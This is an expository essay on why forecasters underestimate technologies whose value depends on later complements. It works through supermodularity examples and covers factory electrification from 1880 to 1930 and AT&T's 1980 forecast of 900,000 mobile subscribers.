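# Why forecasters underestimate technologies whose value comes from later ecosystems

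## What complements are and why forecasts leave them out

A technology forecast estimates what a new technology will do, how many people will adopt it, or what it will be worth. Companies rely on such forecasts before they build factories, and governments before they write rules. Historians have collected many forecasts that were far too low. A good share of these were for inventions that were worth little alone but a great deal once other people had built products, networks and working methods around them. Electric power, the mobile phone, the web and the smartphone arguably belong in this group. Forecasts for artificial intelligence may have the same problem, because what an AI model can do in a test depends on the tools and software around it.

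Economists call these later additions complements. A complement is a product, service, skill or practice that raises the value of another when people use the two together. Petrol, paved roads and knowing how to drive are all complements of the car. A platform is a technology on which others build products that its maker did not design. For example, the firm that wires a house does not design the kettle, lamp or television that the owner plugs in. An ecosystem is the whole set of complements around a platform. The car's ecosystem includes mechanics, driving schools, insurers and supermarkets on ring roads.

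A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A single telephone is useless, but each new subscriber gives the existing ones another person to call. A complement also adds value, but it is another thing used with the product rather than another user. A large number of users attracts firms that make complements, and the complements attract more users.

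The broadest of these terms is general-purpose technology. In *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, Bresnahan (2012) sets three conditions: many industries use the technology, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. The steam engine is the textbook example. Its inventors wanted a pump for flooded mines, and for a long time people thought of it only as a pump. Later it powered textile mills, ships and trains, each of which needed inventions of its own.

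### Performance, adoption, value and uses

A forecast can be wrong about a technology's performance (how fast, heavy or accurate it will be), its adoption (how many people or firms will have it by a given date), its economic value (what it will earn or save, and for whom) or its uses (what people will do with it). Success on one is a poor guide to success on the others. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, flew superbly, but it cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars, as the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg recalls in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996). Guglielmo Marconi was right that radio would work and that navies and steamship companies would want it, but he expected it to carry private messages between two points and did not foresee broadcasting. *The New York Times* covered the transistor in a regular column called "News of Radio" and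 suggested that it might lead to better hearing aids. The transistor did improve hearing aids, but the forecast badly underestimated its value.

Some famous forecasting errors were about engineering and had nothing to do with complements. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged the gas turbine impractical for aircraft because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, when existing engines weighed a little over one. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

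The computer is harder to classify. Before 1950 the prevailing view was that a few machines would satisfy the whole world's demand. Rosenberg is rather forgiving about this, since the machine people knew was the ENIAC, which filled a room more than 100 feet long, needed 18,000 vacuum tubes to work at the same time, and had a small market as it stood. The transistor and the integrated circuit, which came later, can be called either improvements to the computer or complements that ended up inside it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, instead treat the remark attributed to IBM's Thomas Watson, that the world needed five computers, as a mistake about demand. As machine arithmetic became cheaper, people found far more things to calculate. So one bad forecast has at least three possible causes: the product got better,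 the complements arrived, or the price fell. Most historical cases are mixed in this way, which makes it hard to work out how much of an error came from the complements.

### A worked example

A platform might be worth 100 on its own, 180 with complement A, 150 with complement B, and 320 with both. A car is roughly like this. Good roads help even if a driver has only one tank of fuel, and filling stations help even if the roads are mud, but both together let the driver cross a country.

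A careful forecaster might study each complement separately, find that A adds 80 and B adds 50 to the original 100, and predict a total of 230. The true figure is 320, because A and B add another 90 when both are present, which the forecaster can't discover by studying either one alone.

Now suppose each complement has a one-half probability of arriving, independently of the other. The four possible outcomes are then equally likely, and their average value is 187.5. The table compares these outcomes with three forecasts: 100, from someone who ignores complements; 187.5, from someone who weights them by their probability; and 320, from someone who assumes both will arrive. A minus sign means the forecast was too low.

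| What arrives | Value | Error of forecasting 100 | Error of forecasting 187.5 | Error of forecasting 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 | +87.5 | +220 |
| A only | 180 | −80 | +7.5 | +140 |
| B only | 150 | −50 | +37.5 | +170 |
| Both | 320 | −220 | −132.5 | 0 |
| Average | 187.5 | −87.5 | 0 | +132.5 |

With these numbers the enthusiast does worse than the sceptic: 132.5 too high on average, against 87.5 too low. That ranking depends on the probabilities. If A arrives with probability p and B with probability q, the expected value is

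100 + 80p + 50q + 90pq.

This comes to 113.9 when both probabilities are one in ten, so the sceptic's forecast of 100 is decent. If both are nine in ten, it comes to 289.9, and the sceptic has missed most of the value.

The expected value also depends on whether A and B arrive independently. If each still has a chance of one half, it rises to 210 when they always arrive together or not at all, and falls to 165 when one always arrives but never both. Real complements probably tend to arrive together, because whatever makes a platform attractive to one outside firm usually makes it attractive to others.

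The general property behind the example is called supermodularity. In words: each addition is worth at least as much when more of the other additions are already in place. B adds 50 to the platform alone and 140 to the platform that already has A. In symbols, for any two sets of components S and T,

V(S ∪ T) + V(S ∩ T) ≥ V(S) + V(T),

where V is value, S ∪ T is everything in either set and S ∩ T is what they share. Put the platform with A for S and the platform with B for T, and the left side is 320 + 100 while the right side is 180 + 150. The difference is the 90 that the careful forecaster missed. Bresnahan (2010), in *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use*, works with the simplest case, two inventions with nothing in common, where the condition becomes V(Tj, Tk) > V(Tj) + V(Tk): the pair is worth more than the sum of the two alone.

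Many additions do not work this way. A second map of the same town adds little for someone who already owns one, and a forecaster who adds up the separate gains of rival products will overestimate the total. The same invention can complement one technology and compete with another. Optical fibre made the laser far more valuable, but it also expanded the capacity of cables, which hurt the prospects of communication satellites during the 1980s.

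### Why complements arrive late

Somebody has to pay to invent complements. The best-known account of why people are slow to do so is *General Purpose Technologies*, a 1992 working paper by Bresnahan and Trajtenberg that was published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995. In it, one industry makes the general-purpose technology and several others use it. When the makers improve the technology, the users' research brings higher returns because there is more to build on. When the users invent new applications, they buy more of the technology, which gives the makers more reason to improve it. Agrawal and colleagues describe this as a positive feedback loop and treat it as the feature that separates general-purpose technologies from other useful ones.

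The makers and users of a technology each pay the full cost of their own inventions but collect only part of the benefit. In a made-up example, the makers' improvement and the users' redesign each cost 50, and the two sides split any gain equally. If only one side invests, the gain is 40, so the investor receives 20 and loses 30. If both invest, the gain is 160, so each receives 80 and comes out 30 ahead. Each side would gladly invest if it were sure the other would too, but neither wants to go first, so investment comes too late.

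It can also fail to come at all. Suppose that when both sides invest, competition passes 30 of the 160 on to the final customers, so that each investor receives 65. Each side now nets 15 if both invest, but 20 if it lets the other invest alone. Each does better by not investing, whatever the other does, so nobody invests, although society would have gained 160 for an outlay of 100.

The problem grows when several industries use the technology. A hospital group that finds a new application gives the makers a reason to improve the technology, which then benefits banks and airlines. The hospital group has no reason to count the banks' and airlines' gains when it sets its budget.

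There is fairly good evidence for the costs on the users' side. Economists call inventing by users "co-invention", which includes reorganising work as well as creating new products. Agrawal and colleagues review studies in which the productivity gains from information technology took several years to appear. One of these, by Dranove and others (2014), looked at hospitals that adopted electronic medical records, where the necessary complement was skill. Hospitals with many health-technology workers living nearby cut their costs after some years, while those without such a pool still had substantially higher costs six years later and little benefit.

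The first set of figures has two stable outcomes, one where both sides invest and one where neither does. The technology is identical in both, so a forecaster cannot tell from its specifications which will happen. That depends on what the makers and the users expect each other to do.

### Counting combinations

The number of possible complements grows faster than the number of technologies. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as a plant breeder crosses existing varieties. Since n components can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, doubling the components from 10 to 20 more than quadruples the number of pairs, from 45 to 190. A new technology can pair with each existing one, so it adds 10 possible pairs if there are 10 others and 1,000 if there are 1,000. A successful pair then becomes a component that can be used in further combinations, as the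 light bulb was in the headlight.

Most pairs of ideas are worthless, and the economist Matt Clancy gives "chicken ice cream" as an example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. He assumes that 1 per cent of pairs are useful, so a stock of 100 ideas gives 4,950 pairs and about 49 new ideas. The next round starts with 149 ideas and yields 61 more. Growth looks steady for several rounds and then accelerates sharply, and by the sixth round there are 153 million untested combinations. If each test cost a million dollars, US GDP in 2020 would have covered about 21 million tests. At that point the limit on progress is, as Weitzman puts it, our ability to process potential ideas into usable form, rather than the supply of possibilities.

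Counting pairs shows that nobody can list all of a platform's possible complements, but it does not show that the platform will be valuable. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) treats the productivity of each combination as a draw from a probability distribution in which very good draws are extremely rare. Clancy calculates that, under a normal distribution, an inventor whose best technique is five standard deviations above the average must try more than three million combinations to find a better one. In Jones's model, the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations and the increasing rarity of good ones roughly cancel, which produces steady growth. A forecaster who multiplies a platform's value by the number of its possible complements will therefore greatly overestimate it.

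### Four explanations of the error

None of this explains why forecasters would tend to leave complements out, since anyone who knew the arithmetic could allow for it. There are at least four possible explanations, and each would show up differently in the historical record.

One explanation is that people judge a new technology as a substitute for something they already have. Rosenberg gives many examples. In the 1830s and 1840s, people thought of railways as feeders for the canals, useful where the ground was too rough to dig. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy", and the telegraph company Western Union turned down the chance to buy it for $100,000. In 1915, the chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company expected the wireless telephone mainly to reach places where nobody could string a wire. If this habit explains the underestimates,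 forecasts should be about the size of the old market, or of the gap in it, and the forecasters' working should contain many comparisons with the old product. Rosenberg himself points out that this explanation doesn't fit the laser or electricity, which had no obvious predecessor to replace.

The laser was underestimated for a different reason, because its decisive complement did not yet exist in a usable form. According to Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for the work behind it, Bell Laboratories' patent department at first refused to apply for a patent because "optical waves had never been of any importance to communications", which was true at the time. Optical fibre in the early 1960s was too primitive to carry telephone traffic, and without better fibre the laser was of no particular use to a telephone company. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once.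 The first fibre-optic one, in 1988, carried 40,000, and by the early 1990s engineers were installing cables for nearly 1.5 million.

The case is persuasive because the oversight lasted so long. Rosenberg mentions an excellent 1981 book on the telecommunications industry that doesn't discuss fibre at all, though its author had twenty more years of evidence than the lawyers did. Still, the time between an invention and its complements varies a good deal. Cheap electricity from the 1880s led almost at once to an industry making aluminium by electrolysis, while the factory motor took decades to matter. Where this explanation holds, the crucial complement should date from after the forecast, and it should be hard to find anyone who described it beforehand.

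Sometimes, though, the relevant knowledge does exist and is simply in somebody else's head. Bresnahan calls this entrepreneurial knowledge, meaning what one firm knows about the possibilities of another firm or industry, and builds a small model around it. An inventor considers an invention A, which costs r to develop and earns V(A) alone. Combined with some other invention B it would create an extra value V(A,B), of which the inventor would keep a share λ. The inventor's expected profit is

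V(A) − r + λ · V(A,B) · k,

where k is the probability, in the inventor's own estimate, that a suitable B can be found. Say that A costs 20 and earns 10 alone, and that the inventor would keep half of an extra 60. The profit is then 30k − 10, and the project is worth starting only if k exceeds one third. An inventor who puts k at one tenth expects to lose 7 and gives up. Once somebody has put B on the market, everyone can look at it, and the estimate may jump to eight tenths, which turns the loss into a profit of 14. So ignorance of other people's plans does two kinds of damage. It makes the forecast too low, and it holds back the inventions that would have proved it too low.

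Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, a June 2026 column by the economist Shane Greenstein, describes the same pattern from the market's perspective. The law, named after the policy analyst Roy Amara, holds that people overestimate a technology's short-run effect and underestimate its long-run effect. Greenstein attributes both errors to a fixation on the technology itself. Designers overlook short-run friction, such as purchasing rules, training, and departments with different priorities. They also overlook what accumulates in the long run, once thousands of firms have each solved a piece of the problem.

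A small example in the column is VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists did not mind the diagnostic help, but coloured overlays that they could show to patients won them over. Their daily problem was patients who heard the diagnosis and went home without treatment. Any dentist could have explained this, but the designers learned it only by leaving the laboratory. A larger example is digital music. MP3 files worked well in the 1990s, but the industry fell into lawsuits, and an observer around the time of Napster, the file-sharing service, might fairly have concluded that the technology had been oversold. Streaming emerged only after different parties had supplied licensing terms, patent pools, players, online shops and subscription payments.

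Amara's law is an appealing summary of experience, but it is hard to test. Its "short run" and "long run" have no set lengths, so almost any technology that disappoints and then succeeds will fit. The claim about scattered knowledge is easier to check. If it is correct, someone in another firm or trade should have known at the time what the forecaster missed.

The last explanation comes from psychology and needs no facts about industry at all. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events. The same event, described in more detail, gets a higher number. Formally, the judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is

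P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)],

where s is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each. Break H into named parts and more evidence comes to mind. People give a higher probability that someone died of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than that the person died of "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths. Tversky and Koehler considered whether people were merely taking the list as a hint from the experimenter. They had each person take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. No one could read a hint into a digit of that sort, and the estimates still added up to more than 100 per cent.

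Under the theory, a forecaster who gives "this technology will find some large new market" a strength of 2 and "it will not" a strength of 8 puts the probability of a new market at 20 per cent. If a colleague then lists surgery, printing and telephone cables as possible markets, and their combined strength is 4, the probability rises to 4 out of 12, or 33 per cent, even though the technology hasn't changed.

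Related experiments used fault trees, which are diagrams that sort everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. A tree for a car that will not start might have branches for the battery, the fuel, the ignition and all other causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978), found people "quite insensitive" to what had been left out of such a tree. Russo and Kolzow, in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), tested three explanations and judged only availability to be a broad threat to estimates of this kind. Availability means that people give too little weight to causes that do not come easily to mind. Expertise does not reliably prevent the error, since Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), found that physicians given brief clinical descriptions also discounted possibilities that nobody had spelled out.

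This is the best-tested of the four explanations, but the tests differ from the forecasting problem. A mechanic who forgets the ignition can be reminded of it, whereas nobody in 1960 could be reminded of a telephone network made of glass. Support theory therefore fits complements that people could have thought of but did not write down, and it fits less well those that nobody could have imagined. Unlike the other three explanations, it also predicts that forecasts with long, vivid lists of future applications should tend to be too high, because a detailed list raises the judged probability whether or not its items are realistic.

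### Whether anyone could have known

Even if everything above is right, forecasters may not be biased, because the missing value may have been impossible to predict. Rosenberg largely takes this view. He suggests that "ignorance" is a better word than "uncertainty" for the laser or the early computer, because nobody had even a marginally informative probability distribution. On his account, the worked example is misleading because it supplies the names of the complements, their values and a probability of one half. Greenstein is blunter about the commercial internet, saying, "Anybody who says they predicted this is selling something." Bresnahan argues that the useful overlap between two industries can be "unknowable" before either has invented anything, even if both talk in good faith, because the joint product is too hypothetical to discuss. An inventor with a low k may therefore have perfectly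 rational expectations.

A second doubt is whether the recorded cases are representative. Luc Soete, an economist who discussed Rosenberg's paper at the conference where it was presented, asked whether historians pick out precisely those technologies whose effects were a surprise. The table above shows how much this selection can distort the record. A forecast of 187.5 is unbiased, because its average error is zero. But technologies that attract neither complement leave little for historians to write about, and if we look only at the cases where both arrived, the same forecast is 132.5 too low every time. We would therefore expect to find many underestimates in the historical record even if forecasters had never been biased. Joel Mokyr, the other discussant, added that past futurologists did not lack imagination. They wrongly expected space travel to be common by the 1990s.

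These objections rule out only some of the evidence. A forecaster can be excused for failing to name A and B if they were unforeseeable. That is a weaker excuse for a forecast of 100, which in effect assigns zero probability to anything unnamed. A forecaster who knew that the steam engine began as a mine pump had some reason to allow for uses that nobody had listed. How much to allow depends on how often such uses have emerged, which has to be estimated from platforms that failed as well as those that succeeded.

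It also helps to look for contemporaries who saw what was coming. While Marconi was thinking about ships, David Sarnoff, who later led the radio company RCA, pictured wireless bringing news and music to every household. Broadcasting was therefore conceivable at the time, and Marconi's failure to think of it looks more like an error than bad luck. This is only modest evidence, because when enough people guess, someone will be right by accident. It is stronger if the person gave reasons that others could have checked.

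## Electric power in factories, 1880 to 1930

Economists often cite the electrification of American factories as a case where a technology's value depended on what people later built around it. The economic historian Paul David made the example famous in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electrical generator). The case is also a fair test of foresight, because engineers argued about electrification at public meetings while it was happening, and much of what they said is in print.

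### From one engine to a motor on every machine

A steam-powered mill usually had one large engine that turned line shafts, which were iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts connected the shorter shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Owners stacked many floors around the engine, according to History News Network. Belts ran between floors through holes in the ceilings, which could also let fire spread.

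In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) used engineering journals to reconstruct how electric motors replaced the engine-driven shafts that powered factory machines. Every shaft in the mill turned all day, even when few machines were working, and turning the shafts alone used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a line shaft broke, a whole room or even the whole factory stopped.

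Factories probably began using electric motors in 1883, at first simply to replace steam engines. By 1895 the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, was receiving electricity from a dam upriver. The motors, one of which drove 1,200 looms, stood in the basement near the old steam engines. They turned the existing shafts, and the floors above were unchanged.

Under the next system, group drive, each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in the early 1890s, each turning an average of about 120 feet of shafting. A foreman could now stop one department without stopping the others, and factories typically burned 20 to 25 per cent less coal. Buildings also began to change shape. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been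 very awkward to power from one central shaft.

Unit drive went further and gave each machine its own motor, which eliminated line shafts. Factories could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Overhead cranes could travel where the belts had been, the rooms were brighter and cleaner, and a breakdown stopped only one machine.

### What unit drive needed

Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, was hard to justify as a way of saving energy. Fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a factory's product, so using a quarter less energy would cut total costs by 0.75 per cent at most. The owner also often had to buy five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to meet its machine's heaviest load, whereas a shared motor only had to meet the average load of its group.

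The main benefit of electric power was higher output. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, told a meeting in 1901 that running machinery on electricity often raised a factory's output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. A 25 per cent rise in output cuts the cost of those inputs per item by a fifth.

To get gains like this across a whole industry, manufacturers needed several complements, including new buildings. Unit drive made possible single-storey factories with the machines in sequence, and with lighter walls because nothing heavy hung from above (David and Wright, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, 2003). But most manufacturers already had a serviceable mill and saw no profit in replacing it. One shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962.

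The machines had to change as well. In 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan called for "a complete re-design of present machine tools" around the motor. By then several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 per cent of their products, but in 1928 a textbook still described built-in motors only as a trend.

Factories got cheap power from electric utilities. The share of their motor capacity that ran on purchased electricity rose from 36 per cent in 1909 to 57 per cent in 1919. David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that the real price of electricity fell by an average of 10 per cent a year between 1912 and 1920.

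Stoppages did more damage in electrified plants, so employers also wanted reliable workers who would stay. David and Wright add that the new factories suited high-school graduates, who could read and calculate well enough to learn one routine after another. Some manufacturers also needed help with the engineering. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and install them free of charge.

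Unit drive was sometimes worthwhile before all of this was in place. The US Government Printing Office added forty presses without adding floor space, and Crocker's reports came before most of the complements were common. But people who spoke at technical meetings were probably enthusiasts with good results to show. An ordinary manufacturer with an old mill had less to gain.

### The productivity surge

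In 1900 electricity lit about 3 per cent of American homes and supplied less than 5 per cent of factory drive, the total capacity for driving machinery. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats these figures from David's 1990 paper. The table below uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
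|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

During the 1920s output grew by 64 per cent, while hours worked fell by 5 per cent and capital grew by only 8 per cent. In American manufacturing, total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by 0.2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929, according to David and Wright. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

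The table also contains a difficulty for anyone who credits the motors alone. The electric share rose by 28 percentage points in the decade when productivity hardly grew, and by 25 points in the decade when it surged. Suppose that electric drive lowers a factory's unit costs by a fraction s, and that a fraction D of all factory drive is electric. Average productivity, compared with a world without electric drive, is then

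1 / (1 − sD).

If s is one fifth, roughly the value Crocker's reports imply, the shares in the table would raise productivity by about 6 per cent in each decade. Productivity actually rose by about 2 per cent in the first decade and 68 per cent in the second.

A plausible explanation is that unit drive and new layouts spread mainly in the 1920s, while the earlier motors mostly turned shafts. No one collected comprehensive figures on which system factories used, so Devine infers the timing from the technical debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of the utilities. David has somewhat more direct evidence. He compared industries and found a strong association between the productivity surge and the spread of secondary motors, which drove tools and machinery on the factory floor.

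Even so, electricity probably caused only part of the rise. If every American factory had converted during the 1920s and gained Crocker's full 30 per cent, that would account for only about half of it. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Investment was high, and Henry Ford's assembly-line methods were spreading. David and Wright attribute the rise to electrification and the new labour market together.

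Britain and Japan provide a partial check, since their circumstances were different. British manufacturing productivity grew by 0.6 per cent a year before the First World War and by 1.9 per cent a year from 1924 to 1937. It grew faster after 1929 than before, and Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. In Japan, manufacturing productivity grew by 2.2 per cent a year from 1908 to 1920, 4.3 per cent in the 1920s, and 2.2 per cent again in the 1930s. Both countries support a link between productivity growth and electrification, but part of Japan's gain came in a different way, as electric motors allowed small weaving sheds that could never afford steam to mechanise for the first time.

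### Objections to the example

Some economists doubt that electricity was a general-purpose technology. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas (2004), in *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?*, examined how later inventors cited patents from the 1920s. Electrical patents drew on a wide range of earlier work, but the later patents that cited them came from a narrower range of fields than one would expect of a general-purpose technology. Citations are a reasonable test of whether one invention prompted others, but a poor test of the gains in factories, because rearranging machines on a factory floor doesn't produce a patent.

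The economic historian Alexander Field has questioned whether historians need the concept of a general-purpose technology. David and Wright share some of this unease, worrying that the concept "may be getting out of hand" as other economists' lists include the waterwheel, the laser, the internet and the factory system. The label matters little for the history of factories, since manufacturers needed new buildings and cheap power whatever we call the technology. It matters more when somebody uses electricity to predict how long another technology will take.

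In the late 1980s economists were puzzled that productivity was growing slowly even though computers were widespread. David suggested that computers had reached roughly the point that electric motors had reached around 1900. The economist Jack Triplett objected that computer prices had fallen so much faster than electricity prices that the timetable for electrification was irrelevant.

David responded in his 2000 paper with an estimate that the real price of computer services fell by 7.9 per cent a year from 1987 to 1993, compared with 7.0 per cent for electricity from 1899 to 1948. Triplett thought the computer figure was too low because it understated the gains in processing speed, but David replied that larger programs had used up much of the extra speed. Critics also said that computers were spreading faster than motors had. David replied that secondary motors' share of factory drive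 grew by 26.2 per cent a year between 1899 and 1914, close to the 26.4 per cent annual growth in computers' share of the services from business equipment between 1979 and 1997.

David warns that matches like these near-identical growth rates are probably coincidences. The price comparison depends heavily on the years chosen, since the price of electricity fell by only 1.3 per cent a year between 1892 and 1902. His better argument is that the pace of change depends not only on the price of the new input but also on how hard it is to reorganise everything connected to it. When chips get cheaper, for example, firms still have to redesign their offices. He adds that nobody can predict the future course of computing from the curve for electric motors.

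### What people expected

In the spring of 1879, the House of Commons appointed a select committee on electric lighting. Some 34 bills on electric or other improved lighting had already come before Parliament, according to Hansard, the record of its debates. The committee was to consider whether local authorities should adopt electric lighting schemes and whether gas companies should be allowed to supply electric light. Its terms of reference, in Hansard's *Lighting by Electricity*, do not mention motors.

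The main technical question was whether one current could feed many small lamps. William Preece, the Post Office's electrician, had argued at the start of the year that dividing the light in this way was an "absolute ignis fatuus", or will-o'-the-wisp. His claim had a basis in physics. If a fixed voltage drives ten identical lamps connected in series, they receive a tenth of the current that a single lamp would, and each gives off only a hundredth of the heat. Thomas Edison solved the problem by connecting the lamps in parallel and giving each a high resistance, so that each drew little current. Preece had made an engineering mistake rather than failing to foresee complementary technologies.

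The committee's chairman, Lyon Playfair, kept an open mind. The Commons ordered the *Report from the Select Committee on Lighting by Electricity* printed in June, and in October Playfair wrote to Thomas Edison to ask if he could visit Edison's laboratory before sailing home.

The inquiry heard evidence on power, although its terms of reference left it out. The physicist Sir William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, told the committee that a copper wire half an inch thick could carry 21,000 horsepower for 300 miles. The engineer C. W. Siemens recalled this evidence in a lecture, which Chest of Books' *Electrical Transmission And Storage Part 2* reproduces. Thomson's forecast was bold and implied motors at the far end of the wire, but it dealt with transmitting power and left open what a factory might do differently with it.

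Press forecasts of electric light were sometimes too pessimistic and sometimes too optimistic. In February 1879 the journalist Mattieu Williams, who had once helped to promote an incandescent lamp, called electric light "a complete and hopeless failure" wherever cost mattered. The Engineer urged him to reconsider three years later, according to its *This week in 1882*, although the magazine had itself greeted Edison's lamp with scorn, according to its *January 1880*. In June 1879 the New Zealand Herald's *Mr. Edison's Electric Lamp* passed on an overly optimistic report that Edison's company would be ready to light homes within a few months, for no more than four shillings a year per burner. More than twenty years later, about 97 per cent of American homes still had no electric light.

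Early writers on industrial motors usually saw them as a replacement for something familiar. In the late 1880s Hedges, in *Central-Station Electric Lighting*, suggested that lighting stations could sell current during the day to drive small machinery in place of gas engines. In 1891 Louis Bell, an electrical expert who had compared the costs of electricity and steam, described electricity as a convenient way to move power from place to place. These views fit a pattern Rosenberg found with the early railways and the telephone, which people also judged as substitutes for existing technologies.

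Other engineers saw more of electricity's potential in factories. *Looking Back at Electric Motor Use in Factories, Advancements in 1889* (Drives and Controls, 2019) describes how members of two electrical societies toured the C. & C. Electric Motor Company's factory in 1889. The engine room there drove the whole works without the usual massive belts. In the year of Bell's lecture, the mechanical engineer H. C. Spaulding argued that manufacturers were missing electricity's value inside the factory, and he recommended group drive.

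Two years later S. B. Paine, a General Electric salesman, bid to power a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina. His rivals offered large motors to turn the existing type of line shaft. Paine proposed mounting seventeen 65-horsepower motors on the ceiling, which he said would mean less dirt, less risk of fire and no lost floor space. The owners accepted his bid, although it was the most expensive.

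In 1895 a speaker at the American Institute of Electrical Engineers predicted that small electric cranes would transform how factories handled materials once the shafts that carried power to the machines were gone. In 1901 S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

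The factory gains were foreseeable. At least five people described an important part of them between 1891 and 1904 and gave reasons that a mill owner could have checked. It helped that they worked with motors for a living. Their accounts support Bresnahan's explanation that the missing knowledge often exists in another trade, and count against the idea that nobody could have imagined the complements.

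### The size of the gain or its date

Bell and Hedges misjudged the size of the gain because they valued the motor by the engine it would replace, but Crocker had a good idea of it by 1901, at least for a single factory. Nobody seems to have forecast what electrification would do for American manufacturing as a whole, so we cannot say whether the engineers would have predicted a decade like the 1920s.

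The best-informed people misjudged when unit drive would spread. In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn was confident that "the individual drive will soon be adopted for even very small machines". He was right that small machines would adopt it, but unit drive did not become the most common system until after the First World War. In 1926 F. H. Penney of General Electric still found it difficult to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the conditions in a plant.

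David calls this kind of error "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness that comes with age, because forecasters see the distant future more clearly than the obstacles just ahead. Dunn foresaw a motor on every machine, but to get the date right, he would also have had to predict the price of electricity, the design of lathes, and how long thousands of owners would keep mills that still worked.

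## The 1980 forecast of 900,000 mobile phones

By most accounts, the American telephone company AT&T forecast in 1980 that the United States would have about 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The actual number was about 109 million, or about 121 times as many. The forecast became one of the best-known failed forecasts in telecommunications.

Mobile phones existed in 1980, mostly in cars. One powerful transmitter served a whole city, so each call occupied a radio channel citywide. American Heritage's *The Cell-Phone Revolution* (2025) reports that New York had 12 channels and 700 customers. The whole country had about 120,000 mobile phones, and at least 25,000 people were on waiting lists, some of them for ten years. AT&T proposed replacing this with a cellular system, which would divide a city into small areas, each with a low-powered transmitter, so that many callers could use the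 same channel a few miles apart. Davis estimates in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* that this would increase capacity a thousandfold.

### Where the number comes from

The most familiar version of the story credits the forecast to the consulting firm McKinsey. American Heritage reports that AT&T commissioned it in 1980, but names no document. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* adds that McKinsey thought the technology was not worth pursuing, while the newsletter So What? says McKinsey was forecasting the world market. In the mid-1990s, business professors Sheth and Sisodia attributed the 900,000 figure to Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. According to *McCaw/AT&T History*, cable television operator Craig McCaw found the figure in 1981 among projections that AT&T had filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates radio spectrum.

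The best lead on the origin of the 900,000 figure is the submissions that AT&T and Motorola made to the FCC on 4 August 1980. NASA's *Mobile Radio Alternative Systems Study*, from the early 1980s, cites them. NASA considered them consistent with half a per cent of the population having a mobile phone by 1990. That would be about 1.25 million people nationwide, already more than the 900,000 supposedly forecast for 2000. The 900,000 may have covered only the cities where AT&T planned to build, or someone may have garbled the figure later.

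All three attributions could be true, since McKinsey might have done the work for Bell Labs and AT&T might then have filed it. But the evidence shows only that AT&T gave the FCC market estimates in August 1980, and that the 900,000 figure had appeared in print as AT&T's by the mid-1990s. The only support for McKinsey's role is that people have repeated the claim.

The forecast also probably did not lead AT&T to abandon mobile phones. The company had spent $110 million on cellular development since 1969, and it opened the first American commercial system in Chicago in October 1983. It lost its licences a few months later, when an antitrust settlement broke up the company and assigned cellular service to its former regional subsidiaries. American Heritage argues, perhaps correctly, that AT&T gave the licences up willingly because it underestimated their value. Frenkiel (2010), one of the system's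 lead engineers, recalls that the market turned out much larger than "even our most optimistic predictions".

Davis says that when companies first applied for licences, in 1982, the usual estimate of the market was 2 per cent of the population. That was about 4.6 million people, five times the 900,000 forecast but only 4 per cent of the actual figure.

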